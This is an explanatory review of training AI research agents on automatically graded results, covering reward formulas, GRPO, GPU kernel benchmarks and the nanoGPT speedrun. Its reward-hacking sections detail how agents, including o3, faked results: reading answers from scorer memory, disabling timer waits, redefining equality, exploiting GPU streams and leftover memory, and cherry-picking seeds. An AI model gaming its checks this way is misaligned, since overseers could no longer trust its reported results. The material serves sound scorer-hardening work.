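# Training AI researchers on machine learning results that can be checked automatically

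## How a machine learning experiment becomes a reward

In a machine learning experiment, a researcher thinks of a way to train a model better, changes some code, trains the model and measures the result. Language models can now carry out all of these steps, and one that plans, writes code, runs experiments and reads the results is called an agent. Many experiments produce a number, such as an accuracy or a running time, so a program can grade the agent's work without a human reading it. That grade can serve as an outcome reward, a number based on the result of the work, regardless of the steps that led to it.

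Training models on results that can be checked automatically is a method from mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) trained a model to reason by rewarding little more than correct final answers, and the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. AI companies would like to train models to do research in the same way, so that models can improve other models. Some people who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, would like this too, because they have more ideas than researchers to test them. However, experiments are much harder to grade than competition answers.

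### One task from start to finish

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a task that shows each part of the process. The agent receives a set of mathematics problems, working code that trains a small language model on them, and a fixed amount of training time on one GPU (a chip used to train AI models). The unchanged code is the baseline, the existing method whose score a new method must beat. It produces a model that solves 48.0% of a set of validation problems. The agent may try anything from a different learning rate to a new training algorithm.

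A rollout is one complete attempt, ending in a reward. Here it starts with a language model reading the baseline code and proposing an idea, such as storing the best answers from earlier in training and mixing them back in later. A language model then drafts ten versions of the code change in parallel, with up to two chances to repair any that do not fit the existing code, and the system uses the first that fits. Another program finds a free GPU and runs the training. The scorer, the program that runs or reads an experiment and returns the reward, then gives the highest validation accuracy reached during the run, or 0 if the experiment crashed. The stored-answers idea got 39.4%, well below the baseline.

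Si and colleagues put the validation code in a separate file that the agent cannot open or change. They did this to prevent reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In a companion task, where the agent speeds up the training of a small language model, agents several times hacked the reward by altering the model so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict.

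Even with the file locked, the agent gets a score on the validation problems after every experiment, so they are not a held-out test, meaning data or tasks that the agent neither sees nor gets scores on while it works. The agent never trains on these problems, but over hundreds of experiments some ideas will score highest partly because they happen to suit them. Si and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the winning ideas carry over to other data or larger models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues took more precautions in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*: they removed all the correct labels from the agents' computers, had the agents send predictions to a remote scorer, and set aside two other datasets to check the finished methods on.

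Rollouts can be much longer than this. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave agents ten hours on one GPU to turn a raw language model into one that does well on a chosen test. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a model with four billion parameters to write short Python programs. It first measured the untrained model, which solved none of 20 problems. It found training data on the web, wrote a filter to remove anything that resembled the test problems, and started a training run that was far too long. That run timed out 38% of the way through, after nearly six hours. The agent cut the data to a tenth, fixed a missing file and reached 28.7%. With 48 minutes left it started one more run, which reached 37.3%. An outcome reward for all this would be the single number 0.373, with no trace of the wasted six hours or the careful filter. (The test has only 164 problems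 and the agent checked itself on 150 of them, so this was not a strict held-out test either.)

### From a score to a change in the agent

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to change a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The difficulty is knowing what counts as high. Is 0.394 good? Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a simple answer called GRPO (group relative policy optimization): make several attempts at the same task and compare each reward with the others in its group. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

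advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Four results that Si and colleagues list for their mathematics task can serve as an example group, with a mean reward of 0.311 and a standard deviation of 0.243. These results come from a search rather than from training, where each group held 256 rollouts.

| Idea | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Pay slightly more for correct answers with more reasoning steps | 0.656 | +1.42 |
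| Mix stored good answers back into training | 0.394 | +0.34 |
| Pay a bonus for answers unlike the others | 0.192 | −0.49 |
| Predict future rewards with an extra component (crashed) | 0 | −1.28 |

GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout that rollout's advantage. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative advantage become less likely, while two other terms in the formula keep each update small. Credit is very coarse, because the wasted run and the careful filter in a ten-hour rollout would get the same advantage.

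The stored-answers idea has a positive advantage even though it did worse than the baseline, because GRPO compares rollouts only with each other. In a weak group, it reinforces the least bad idea. If all the rewards in a group are equal, as when every attempt crashes, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens most with tasks that are too easy or too hard.

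When scores are noisy, dividing by the standard deviation can turn small random differences into large advantages. Suppose four rollouts make no real difference to the method, and their scores of 48.0, 48.2, 47.9 and 48.1 differ only because each used a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. The best of them gets an advantage of +1.34, almost as much as the real winner in the table. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains agents to answer research questions, and the language model that grades them is a little inconsistent, so it subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

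### The usual reward formulas

Most rewards for machine learning experiments take one of five forms. The examples use results from Si and colleagues, except the last, which uses invented numbers.

| Reward | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 if the result meets a condition, otherwise 0 | If the condition is beating 48.0%, then 65.6% earns 1 and 39.4% earns 0 |
| Raw score | new score | 65.6% accuracy earns 0.656 |
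| Gain over baseline | new score − baseline score | 65.6 − 48.0 = 17.6 points |
| Speed ratio | baseline time ÷ new time | 35.9 minutes ÷ 19.7 minutes = 1.82 |
| Share of a gap closed | (new score − baseline score) ÷ (reference score − baseline score) | Baseline 60, reference 80, new score 75: 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75 |

When a lower number is better, the scorer has to convert it so that better results get higher rewards. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, flip the sign. Si and colleagues use one divided by the error in their text-prediction task. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, use one divided by the running time when the agent's task is to write faster GPU code.

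When GRPO trains an agent on a single task, raw score, gain over baseline and share of a gap all produce the same training if used as rewards, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. The choice among them matters when someone averages over several tasks or sets a threshold.

They also differ in how they score failed runs. If the reward is the gain over baseline and a crash earns 0, the stored-answers idea earns −8.6 points, so the agent would score higher by crashing. Yang and colleagues avoid this by giving −10 to programs that fail completely, plus 0.1 for each stage that the program gets through, while working programs generally score between −1 and 1. Rank and colleagues give a run the untrained model's score if a language model judge catches it cheating. That is reasonable for a benchmark but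 would be too lenient as a training reward, because an agent caught cheating would score no worse than one that did nothing.

Alignment researchers often measure the share of a gap closed, which they call performance gap recovered (PGR). Burns and colleagues (2023) defined it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* for experiments in which a strong model learns from a weak model's flawed labels. This setup stands in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The baseline is the weak teacher's score, and the reference is the score of the same strong model trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as the model trained on correct labels.

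The share of a gap that training closes is only as meaningful as the scores at either end. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the untrained models in *PostTrainBench* average 8.5%, because they often fail to answer in the required format. The developers' own finished versions average 36.2%. Models trained by Claude Opus 4.6 average 25.5%, which closes 61% of the gap. But random guessing would score 25%, so most of that 61% could come from learning to answer in the required format.

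### Training on a score and searching with it

A score can also guide research without changing the agent. Hill-climbing means repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that raise the score. In *The Karpathy Loop*, Kahn (2026) describes a simple version by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which the agent may edit one file to improve one number, and each experiment has a fixed time. In two days the agent ran 700 experiments on a small language model and found 20 changes that sped up its training. Together, these changes also made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. The gains were all in the edited code, and the agent's weights did not change.

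More elaborate searches keep a record of past attempts and feed the good ones back to the agent. Si and colleagues used the same scorer for such a search and for GRPO training. In each round of the search, they used some prompts to present earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline and request a combination of their strengths, and the rest to request something entirely new. The search reached 69.4% on the mathematics task within two rounds. GRPO training raised the average reward from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, but the best idea in each round did not reliably improve. These results are not a clean comparison of the two methods, because the search used frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the training used a much smaller open model, Qwen3-30B.

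Still, the pattern may arise because GRPO raises the average reward, and a safe idea that always runs is good for the average. In the text-prediction task, versions of two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 by the end of training.

Research often needs one excellent result rather than many decent ones, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues train a model's weights on a single problem and keep the best solution it finds. The trained model is only a means of finding that solution. In place of the GRPO advantage, they weight each rollout by e raised to the power of β times its reward, divide by the group's average weight, and subtract 1. They also penalize drifting from the original model and adjust β during training. With β fixed at 10, the four rollouts in the first table would get advantages of about +2.69, −0.73, −0.96 and −0.99, so this method would encourage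 only the best rollout, whereas GRPO also encouraged the second best.

Outcome scores can also be used to select records for a model to imitate, which falls between training and search. In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected complete records of agents training models and kept 350 in which the agent had followed the rules and closed more than half of the gap in score between the raw model and its developer's finished version. They then trained another model, GLM-5.3, to imitate these records. Its score on six *PostTrainBench* tasks rose from 36.56 to 45.61, and to 48.24 when they excluded the poorer decisions. The outcome score is used only to filter runs, so a run that closed 51% of the gap is treated the same as one that closed 95%.

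Whichever way the score is used, it measures the effect of all the changes together. The best recipe for the text-prediction task combined more than ten changes, including wider layers, extra connections and a new learning rate. To find out which ones help, a researcher runs ablations, which means removing one change, training again and seeing how much the score drops. The agents of Wen and colleagues usually did this without being told to, though their score did not directly reward it.

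### How an experiment differs from a mathematics answer

In *DeepSeek-R1*, the model writes its final answer in a set format, and a simple rule compares it with the known correct answer. The check takes moments, grades the same answer the same way every time, and needs no baseline. Training used 512 graded answers per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in total.

Machine learning experiments take a lot of time and compute. In Si and colleagues' text-prediction task, each rollout used eight GPUs for 25 minutes, and their 40 rounds on the mathematics task included only about 10,000 experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on about 2,600 past experiments that took over 171,000 GPU-hours, an average of about 65 each. Because experiments take so much compute, some researchers no longer run every one. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026)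 rewards the agent based on another model's prediction of the experiment's result.

The result is also hard to judge without a comparison. The best recipe from the search trained the text-prediction model to the target in 19.7 minutes, which is a large improvement on the supplied code's 35.9 minutes but still far slower than the human record of 2.1 minutes.

Unlike a correct answer to a mathematics problem, the result of a machine learning experiment can change when the experiment is repeated. The same training code with a new random seed gives a slightly different model and a slightly different score. An agent can exploit this by running one method with many seeds and submitting the run with the best score. Wen and colleagues found their agents doing this and count it as reward hacking. Limiting the number of submissions did not help much, because at any practical limit the agents used their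 submissions more carefully and the same hacks came back.

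## Rewarding faster GPU kernels

A kernel is a small program that performs one step of a computation, such as multiplying two matrices, on the many processors of a GPU at once. Running a language model requires calling kernels repeatedly, so a faster one saves time and power on every call. Few engineers can write good ones. Kernels also suit automatic rewards because most run in milliseconds, while training even a small language model takes minutes or hours.

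The scorer needs an existing program that does the same computation, which serves as the reference. This is usually code in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Scoring then takes four steps:

1. The scorer compiles the agent's kernel. A kernel that doesn't compile fails.
2. It runs the kernel and the reference on the same random inputs and checks that the outputs match, allowing for small rounding differences.
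3. It times both programs over repeated runs.
4. It divides the reference's time by the kernel's time to get the speed ratio, usually called the speedup.

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 250 tasks that most later studies use. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 complete models. In a sequence, the agent can fuse operations, doing several in one kernel to avoid moving intermediate results to the GPU's main memory and back. The scorer checks each kernel on five random inputs.

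To compare models, Ouyang and colleagues count the kernels that are both correct and faster than a threshold p:

fast_p = tasks with a correct kernel whose speedup is greater than p ÷ all tasks

Suppose a model attempts four tasks, gets one wrong, and reaches speedups of 0.8, 1.2 and 2.5 on the others. Its fast_0 is 75%, its fast_1 is 50% and its fast_2 is 25%. In early 2025 DeepSeek-R1 had a fast_1 of 12% on Level 1, 36% on Level 2 and 2% on Level 3. *KernelZero* (2026) still uses the measure. It would be a crude reward, because with a threshold of 1 an agent gains nothing by improving a kernel's speedup from 0.3 to 0.9. Ouyang and colleagues suggest lower thresholds for training, because even getting close to PyTorch's speed is hard.

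### Why raw speedup is a poor reward

Using the speedup itself as the reward is a problem because speedup has no upper limit and some tasks leave far more room for it than others. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this reward suffers from outliers and favours easy kernels. Timing is also noisy. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) got such different times for identical code that it spent 30 minutes measuring each kernel, ran the kernel and the reference in random order, and remeasured any speedup above 3x on a second GPU.

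If a group of four kernels has speedups of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and a spurious 40, the mean is 10.9 and the standard deviation is 16.8. GRPO then gives the three valid kernels almost identical negative advantages, which trains the model away from all three and gives it almost no signal about which is best.

One remedy is to reward the logarithm of the speedup and clip it. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari, 2026) uses the base-2 logarithm, so each doubling of speed adds 1, and keeps the result between −0.5 and 4. These limits correspond to speedups of about 0.71 and 16. The baseline is sequential code, so a speedup of 16 is less suspicious than it would be against PyTorch. With this method, the four rewards become 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 4.

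| Speedup | Advantage with raw speedup | Advantage with clipped logarithm | Advantage with raw speedup if the scorer gives the spurious kernel 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −0.58 | −0.65 | +0.38 |
| 1.2 | −0.58 | −0.57 | +0.57 |
| 1.3 | −0.57 | −0.50 | +0.76 |
| 40 (spurious) | +1.73 | +1.73 | −1.72 |

Taking the logarithm separates the genuine kernels a little better, but the spurious one still gets an advantage of +1.73. When three rewards in a group of four are close together and the fourth is far higher, GRPO gives the fourth about this advantage, regardless of the size of the gap. Clipping helps more in training methods that subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, where it would reduce the spurious kernel's advantage from 29.1 to 2.8. Li and colleagues clip rewards at 1.5 standard deviations from the mean but then normalize within the group again, which in this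 example would return the spurious kernel's advantage to +1.73. Training with GRPO therefore still requires detecting spurious kernels.

Dai and colleagues rewarded milestones instead of the speedup itself. A wrong kernel earns −1 and a correct one earns 1. The reward rises to 2 if the correct kernel takes over 5% less time than plain PyTorch, and to 3 if it also beats the same code optimized by PyTorch's own compiler by that margin. If all four kernels in the example reached both milestones, each would earn 3, so the fake would gain no advantage over the genuine ones. The drawback is that a kernel 10% faster than the reference earns as much as one ten times faster.

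Even so, milestones produced faster kernels. When Dai and colleagues rewarded the same model for raw speedup instead, 96.8% of its kernels were correct, compared with 98.8% with milestones. But only 60.4% beat compiled PyTorch, compared with 96.8% with milestones, and the average speedup was 1.25 times rather than 2.11 times. This is one comparison on one model, but the difference is large.

### What training on these rewards achieved

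*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train QwQ-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, on 180 KernelBench tasks. A correct kernel scores 0.3 plus its speedup, and a wrong one scores 0. The model gets four turns at each task and sees the errors and timings from earlier turns. Each turn's reward is its own score plus 0.4 times the next turn's score, 0.16 times the one after that, and so on. Suppose the first kernel fails, the second is correct with a speedup of 0.5 (half the baseline speed), and the third is correct with a speedup of 1.1. Their scores are 0, 0.8 and 1.4. If there is no fourth turn, their rewards are 0.54, 1.36 and 1.4, so the failed attempt still gets some credit for leading to good kernels. Training on single attempts produced just as many correct kernels, but the average speedup was 0.85, compared with 1.10 for training on four turns.

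Baronio and colleagues also tried rewarding kernels that merely compile, much as Yang and colleagues reward programs for each stage they get through. The model then concentrated on writing kernels that compiled, whether or not they were correct.

Li and colleagues also used GRPO, but put scores into the prompt as well. The model sees two earlier kernels with their speedups, explains why one is faster, and then writes a new one. The average speedup was 3.12, against 2.41 for GRPO without the comparison. The median was only 1.42, because a few huge speedups, including one of 120, pull up the average. A scorer can't simply reject these outliers, because some are real. In one task the reference multiplies a full matrix by a diagonal one (a matrix with zeros everywhere off the diagonal) and wastes most of its time multiplying by zero. The trained model wrote a kernel that skipped the zeros and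 ran 64 times faster. More seriously, Li and colleagues trained and tested on the same 250 tasks, as Dai and colleagues point out, so they had no held-out test.

Dai and colleagues created 6,000 tasks, many by having a language model chain together up to five PyTorch operations. They removed any that closely resembled KernelBench. They trained Seed1.6, a ByteDance model, as an agent that could compile, test and time its kernels over as many as 150 turns. They used PPO, which is older than GRPO and compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of with the other rewards in a group. The first attempt collapsed after 17 training steps, partly because kernel code was rare in the model's original training data. Training became stable after they had the model imitate its own successful rollouts and trained the second network in advance.

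Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained a much stronger model. They added 1 to a correct kernel's speedup, subtracted 1.8, and passed the result through an S-shaped function that keeps the reward between 0 and 1. A correct kernel that is only as fast as compiled PyTorch earns 0.55, and doubling its speed adds only 0.22. As the formula would suggest, correctness improved far more than speed.

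| Study | Correct, before and after | Average speedup, before and after | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baronio and colleagues | 56% → 82% | 0.53 → 1.10 | Plain PyTorch |
| Li and colleagues | 98.8% → 99.6% | 1.36 → 3.12 | Plain PyTorch |
| Dai and colleagues | 74.0% → 98.8% | 0.69 → 2.11 | Compiled PyTorch |
| Tehrani and colleagues | 43.7% → 77.0% | 0.73 → 0.81 | Compiled PyTorch |

For Li and colleagues, "before" means after two earlier stages of training on working code. The rows shouldn't be read as a ranking because they use different averages and numbers of attempts. The first two use ordinary averages, and the last two use geometric means, which outliers affect less. Baronio and colleagues count the best of 128 kernels per task, while GPT-5 had one attempt. Tehrani and colleagues also built a search system that generates and refines many kernels. It reached an average speedup of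 2.12, a much larger improvement than training produced in their study.

### How agents fake a fast kernel

The simplest hack is to call the reference code. Baronio and colleagues saw small models copy the PyTorch code, or write a broken kernel with an instruction to fall back on PyTorch if it failed. GRPO makes this worse, because if 15 attempts in a group of 16 fail and the other is a hack, the hack gets an advantage of +3.87. Stronger models hacked more subtly, writing kernels for the easy operations in a sequence and leaving the computationally intensive one to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues gave 0 to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made functions, and Dai and colleagues block those functions while the kernel runs. Tehrani and colleagues trace the code to confirm that the program can reach the new kernel, since some models wrote one and never called it.

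Tracing can't show whether the kernel does anything useful. Some of GPT-5's kernels copied a finished result or added zero to it, so Tehrani and colleagues also have a language model read the code.

Other kernels skip work that the test inputs don't require. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, caught GPT-5.5 doing this with ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench's inputs for this task were all positive, so the kernel returned them unchanged and scored a speedup of 374. It did the real computation for inputs of any other size, so varying the size would not have exposed it. Li and colleagues test on 1,000 random inputs instead of five, but that wouldn't expose it either if the inputs were all positive. Zhang and colleagues run hidden tests with the inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 or −1.

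Agents can also exploit the timer. A GPU can work on several queues of tasks, called streams, and KernelBench timed only the main one. In the first training run by Li and colleagues, 82 of the 250 kernels moved their work to another stream, which produced a false overall speedup of 18x. Other kernels returned a placeholder and did the computation only when the scorer checked the answer, after the clock had stopped. The scorer can prevent both exploits by waiting for every stream to finish before stopping the clock, and by checking that the output is an ordinary block of numbers already in memory. An agent may also tamper with the timing functions. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) prevents this by running the timing and accuracy checks in separate processes that the kernel can't reach.

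Leftover data in GPU memory caused the best-known failure. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced an agent called the AI CUDA Engineer and claimed that it made common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers tested the kernels, and one reported in a post cited by Dai and colleagues that a kernel with a claimed 150-fold speedup was actually three times slower than the reference. Sakana then acknowledged that the agent had found a flaw in the scorer's handling of memory that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. This kind of flaw arises when the reference runs first and its answer stays in GPU memory. A kernel that allocates memory for its output and writes nothing may be given the same memory, with the correct answer already in it. Running the kernel before the reference, or overwriting the memory between the two runs, prevents this.

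Sakana followed up in September 2025 with robust-kbench, a stricter set of tests that also uses language models to check kernels. According to Turing, which has its own kernel benchmark, the measured speedup fell from 3.13x to 1.49x once Sakana removed contaminated tasks.

Models also cheat outside training. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI capabilities. When asked for a fast kernel, o3 wrote a program that searched the scorer's running code for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the function that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish. In another run, o3 redefined equality in PyTorch so that any output would count as correct.

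METR found that o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because the agent can read the whole scoring function, although the tasks are also harder.

Telling o3 not to cheat barely helped. METR asked it to speed up a training program, running each version of the prompt 20 times. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reprints the results, in which o3 planned to hack the reward in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. Yet when METR asked o3 whether one of its hacks followed the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten. METR recommends using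 a monitor to find hacks and then fixing the scorer, because penalizing detected hacks could teach a model to hide them better.

Hacking was still common in 2026. In March, *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) flagged 14.5% of an agent's submissions as reward hacking. In July, Zhang and colleagues' hidden tests affected results on 14% of KernelBench problems, though some of those failures were numerical errors rather than hacks. Among the 453 kernels that still beat the reference after the stricter tests, two language model judges and a manual review identified only four hacks. Nobody appears to have published a comparable rate for the last months of 2026.

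### Plain or compiled PyTorch as the reference

Even a genuine speedup depends on the reference the kernel is compared with. Plain PyTorch runs operations one at a time, with at least one kernel for each. Compiled PyTorch analyzes the whole sequence first and fuses operations where it can, so it already does some of what the agent is supposed to learn. In tests by Dai and colleagues, kernels by Claude Opus 4.5 were faster than plain PyTorch on 90.4% of tasks and faster than compiled PyTorch on 66.4%. For the complete models in Level 3, the average speedup that Li and colleagues report falls from 2.96× to 1.98× when they switch to the compiled reference.

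Compiled PyTorch is sometimes easier to beat than plain PyTorch, because compiled code has a small overhead each time it runs, which matters for very short tasks. On the single-operation tasks in Level 1, DeepSeek-R1 beat plain PyTorch 12% of the time and compiled PyTorch 38% of the time. The safest reference is therefore the faster version on each task, which Turing uses in its benchmark. The top milestone of Dai and colleagues has the same effect because it requires beating both versions.

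A single PyTorch setting can matter more than the compiler. On NVIDIA GPUs released since 2020, one line of code lets PyTorch multiply matrices on faster circuits, with slightly less precision. KernelBench leaves this setting off, so an agent can get a large speedup by turning it on. Zhang and colleagues turned it on in the reference, which cut GPT-5.5's average speedup on Level 2 from 1.67 to 0.88. When they also applied the hidden tests, its average across all levels fell from 1.43 to 0.88, and none of the seven models tested wrote kernels that were faster than plain PyTorch on average.

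Each model in that study had five independent tries at each task and no feedback, so an agent that can test its kernels would probably do better. The result also depends on the number format. In BF16, a less precise format for which PyTorch uses the faster circuits by default, GPT-5.5 reached an average speedup of 1.63 on Level 2.

Lin and colleagues compare kernels with a hardware limit as well as with other software. They calculate the shortest time in which the hardware could do the required arithmetic and move the required data. They then score a kernel by how close it comes to this limit, with 0.5 for matching a baseline and 1 for reaching the limit. The limit doesn't change when PyTorch improves. A kernel that appears to beat it should be checked closely, because it may be a hack or may use a method that needs less arithmetic, as the kernel for the diagonal matrix did.

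## Rewarding faster model training

A faster kernel speeds up a single operation. A scorer can also reward an agent for speeding up a whole training run, so the agent can change the model's design and the training method as well as the kernels. Most of this work uses the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Si and colleagues based their text-prediction task on it.

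The model has 124 million parameters and learns from FineWeb, a collection of web text. Contestants train it on eight H100 GPUs until its validation loss reaches 3.28, and the score is the time this takes. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it didn't train on. At 3.28, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 3.8% (as a geometric mean). Contestants may change almost anything except the data.

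The competition began in May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a 2025 post on the competition's history, the record was down to 3 minutes by January 2025. It barely changed until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months.

A separate optimizer track counts training steps instead of minutes. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights, and it makes one change per step. On this track, contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning rate and the starting weights. A step may take any amount of time, so the method that needs the fewest steps could still be slower to run.

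### Where the speedup came from

In April 2026, METR classified the 77 records set up to March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. A METR researcher, with help from Claude Code, rated how obvious each idea was and identified where it came from. Speedups multiply, so the last column below gives shares of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, rounded to the nearest 5%.

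| Kind of idea | Combined speedup | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| **By depth** | | |
| Shallow or moderate | 21x | 90% |
| Deep or breakthrough | 1.5x | 10% |
| **By origin** | | |
| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7x | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0x | 30% |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6x | 15% |

One record came from switching to FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool, which made training 30% faster. The only invention among the first 20 records was an optimizer called Muon. A third of the later records were inventions, because contributors had already used most of the known techniques. An agent that began at the original starting point and was rewarded for speed could therefore earn most of its reward by applying other people's work.

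By 2026, each new record was a small gain. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how three Yale students tried dozens of ideas that failed before they took 0.6 seconds off the record in May. Four of METR's 77 records credit an AI system alongside a human. *Aster* (2026) reports gains of 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6% for three of them. The fourth system, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring one setting, a bug that human contributors had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but added that recent human records looked much the same.

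The fastest time reported by mid-2026 also came from an AI system. BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results* describes how the company Recursive used one to cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

### Turning the speedrun into a reward

In *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) argues that the speedrun suits training agents as well as testing them. A run takes under two minutes on the main track and 15 to 20 minutes on the optimizer track, and the rules are clear. Bakouch would give the agent a positive reward for beating the latest record and zero or less for failing. The task gets harder as contestants improve the record.

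Agents rarely beat the record. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, about 85% of GRPO groups of 16 contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them. A reward based on the number of training steps or seconds gives the agent credit for getting closer to the record.

That kind of reward needs a rule for runs that never reach the target. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) gives agents the optimizer track with a baseline of 3,325 steps, and scores a run that misses the target at more than 7,000. This works for a search, which only needs to pick out the best result. In GRPO training, such a score would cause the same problem as a spurious kernel, because a single miss would leave the other attempts in its group with almost identical advantages.

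Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, did train a model on the speedrun. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, proposed changes, and a frontier model wrote the code. In the basic version, the reward was the time taken to reach 3.28, with a bonus for ending further below it. In the other version, they charged the agent for the time each experiment used:

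relative reward = reward − reward rate × time used

The reward rate is an estimate, from earlier attempts, of how much reward good solutions earn per unit of time. If it is 0.004 per second, a program that earns 0.80 in 100 seconds scores 0.80 − 0.004 × 100 = 0.40, while one that earns 0.82 in 300 seconds scores −0.38. A program that crashed immediately would score about 0 and beat the slower one, so Tian and Yang treat every failure as if it had run for the full time limit and give it a penalty of 10.

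Given the same total time, the agent trained with the charge got below the target loss of 3.28 by a margin 85.7% larger than the agent trained without it. This improvement in loss doesn't mean that training became 85.7% faster, because the speedrun gives no credit for going below the target.

Karpathy's loop, now usually called autoresearch, fixes the training time and scores the loss, which avoids the problem of missed targets. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes each experiment as training a small model for five minutes on one H100. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the validation text using the model's predictions, and lower is better. Any program that runs gets a usable score, even if the idea behind it is bad. As in Si and colleagues' tasks, the validation text isn't a held-out test.

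Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that the company lowered the best score on this task from 0.9372 to 0.9109, equivalent to reaching the same loss 1.3 times faster. When Recursive's system started from a plain, older design instead, it reached 0.9344, still slightly better than the previous best.

Agents try to cheat on training speed much as they do on kernels. METR (2026) saw this on early versions of its speedrun task and rebuilt the scorer. The agent now edits one file, and a protected program times the run. That program also calculates the loss itself from the model's predictions and checks that the model starts untrained, so the agent can't load a trained one.

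### From reproducing records to setting them

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of agents on the speedrun, and it only measured whether they could reproduce what people had already done. It has 19 tasks, made from successive records. In each task, the agent started with the previous record's code and had to match the next record, with or without hints that ranged from pseudocode to a description like a research paper. The best models of the time struggled even with detailed hints.

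That test is now hard to interpret because newer models have memorized the records. When METR started Opus 4.7 from a five-minute record of November 2024, the agent wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements, and named one. METR therefore threw out those runs and restarted from record 78, set in March 2026 at 85.56 seconds. None of the models it questioned showed knowledge of any later record.

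METR gave six agents up to $10,000 and five days each, with 32 GPUs. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran the code again. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimates that a 1% gain takes about 16 hours of human work, based on interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates, but calls this figure very uncertain. On that estimate, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each did two or three days of one person's work.

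The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 70% of them. The best was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which it found by studying how long each step took. The maintainer rejected others as brittle. For instance, GPT-5.5 stopped updating a large part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the 3.28 target. This saves time in the speedrun, but it only makes sense if training ends at exactly that loss.

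### Prime Intellect's two studies

Prime Intellect, where Bakouch works, has run the largest public experiments on the optimizer track. The company sells computing power and tools for training models, so it stands to gain if other companies want to train agents on tasks like this one. It has published the logs of both studies.

For Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), two agents, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, worked for two weeks on the company's idle GPUs. Together they made about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. The reference version of Muon needed 3,500 steps. The best public record at the start was 3,225 steps, according to *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, Prime Intellect's archive of the runs.

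| Phase | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent search | 3,100 | 3,296, then 3,205 after the agents exchanged notes |
| 2. New ideas only | No improvement | No improvement |
| 3. Continued from earlier work | 3,040 | 3,037 |
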